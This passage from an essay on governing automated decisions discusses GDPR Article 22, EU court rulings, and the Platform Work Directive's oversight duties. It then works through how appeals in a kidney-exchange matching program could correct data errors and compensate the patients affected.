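Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes them with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

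An organization can therefore avoid Article 22 by having a human make the final decision, which is the kind of arrangement Green worries about. The EU's Court of Justice limited this option in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, ruling that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it.

In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court ruled that handing over a complex formula is not an adequate explanation. It suggested that an organization could tell people how different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but for an optimizer it would leave out the effect of other people's data.

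The Platform Work Directive of 2024 fits optimizers that assign deliveries or rides better than the AI Act does. It covers automated systems that make or support decisions about people's work, whether or not they count as AI. A program that dispatches the nearest courier could therefore fall under the directive even if the AI Act doesn't treat it as high-risk.

The directive also comes closer to meeting all the conditions for effective oversight. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their systems, who have the competence, training and authority to override decisions. The directive protects these staff from dismissal or discipline for doing so. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how individual decisions affect working conditions and equal treatment, with workers' representatives involved. If they find a high risk of discrimination, they must take steps such as changing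 the system or ending its use.

A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation and a review of a decision. If it violated their rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, offer compensation.

A directive takes effect mainly through the laws that member states pass. They had until December 2, 2026 to pass them, according to Ius Laboris' *EU Platform Work Directive*. Some were slow to start. Before the deadline, the law firm CMS's *From gig to guarantee* reported that Hungary had taken no steps.

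### Appeals that run the program again

The main argument for rule-level oversight is that values enter the system through its rules. A committee can affect every future H1 by changing the bonus for hard-to-match patients, which a reviewer who intervenes for one H1 leaves unchanged. But a patient can reasonably reply that a better rule next year doesn't help them now. If the hospital recorded the wrong blood type, someone needs to correct that patient's record, and a committee studying group averages is unlikely to notice the error.

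An appeals process can meet this objection if it distinguishes between kinds of complaint:

| Complaint | Example | What should change if the complaint succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| The data are wrong | A past organ donation is missing | The record, followed by a new run |
| The program broke the rule | Someone entered a cap of three instead of four | The program, followed by a new run for everyone |
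| The rule is bad | The objective gives hard-to-match patients no priority | The objective, normally for future runs |

Even a justified correction can hurt somebody who did nothing wrong. Suppose a clerk enters the wrong blood type for the donor in pair 3. The program therefore rules out {1,2,3,4} and chooses {1,5,H1} and {7,8,9,10}, which gives seven transplants. Pair 3 discovers the mistake and appeals. With the correct data, the program would choose the plan with ten. Patients 2, 3, 4 and 6 would gain transplants, but H1 would lose one.

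If the scheme guarantees every existing offer, the new run cannot improve on seven transplants, and pair 3 gains nothing from winning the appeal. If it guarantees none, H1 bears the consequences of the clerk's mistake. Under British rules, the resolution depends on whether the national organization or a hospital made the error.

The best way to avoid the choice is to find mistakes before anyone receives an offer. Participants can check their own data before the run, and the scheme can allow a short period for corrections between a provisional run and the announcement. The operator should keep the same lottery numbers or tie-breaking order when rerunning the program. Otherwise, people could lose their places for reasons unrelated to the correction.

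If offers have already gone out, the scheme can still rerun the program with the correct data to see who lost because of the error. In this example, it would find four patients, only one of whom appealed. Patients 2, 4 and 6 had no mistake in their own files and no reason to complain, but they have as good a claim to a remedy as patient 3. The scheme could give all four priority in the next run, though a kidney that arrives three months late isn't full compensation. School districts have more options, because they can sometimes add a seat for a wrongly rejected pupil without removing anyone else.

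Not every appeal needs a new plan. If H1 proves a past donation worth one point, but inclusion required three, the operator can correct the record and explain that the result would have been the same. It should still count the appeal, because one missing donation may be a clerical error, but twenty from one hospital would suggest a problem with how that hospital enters its data. If type O patients repeatedly lose appeals even though their records are accurate, the committee should examine the formula, as the lung committee eventually did.
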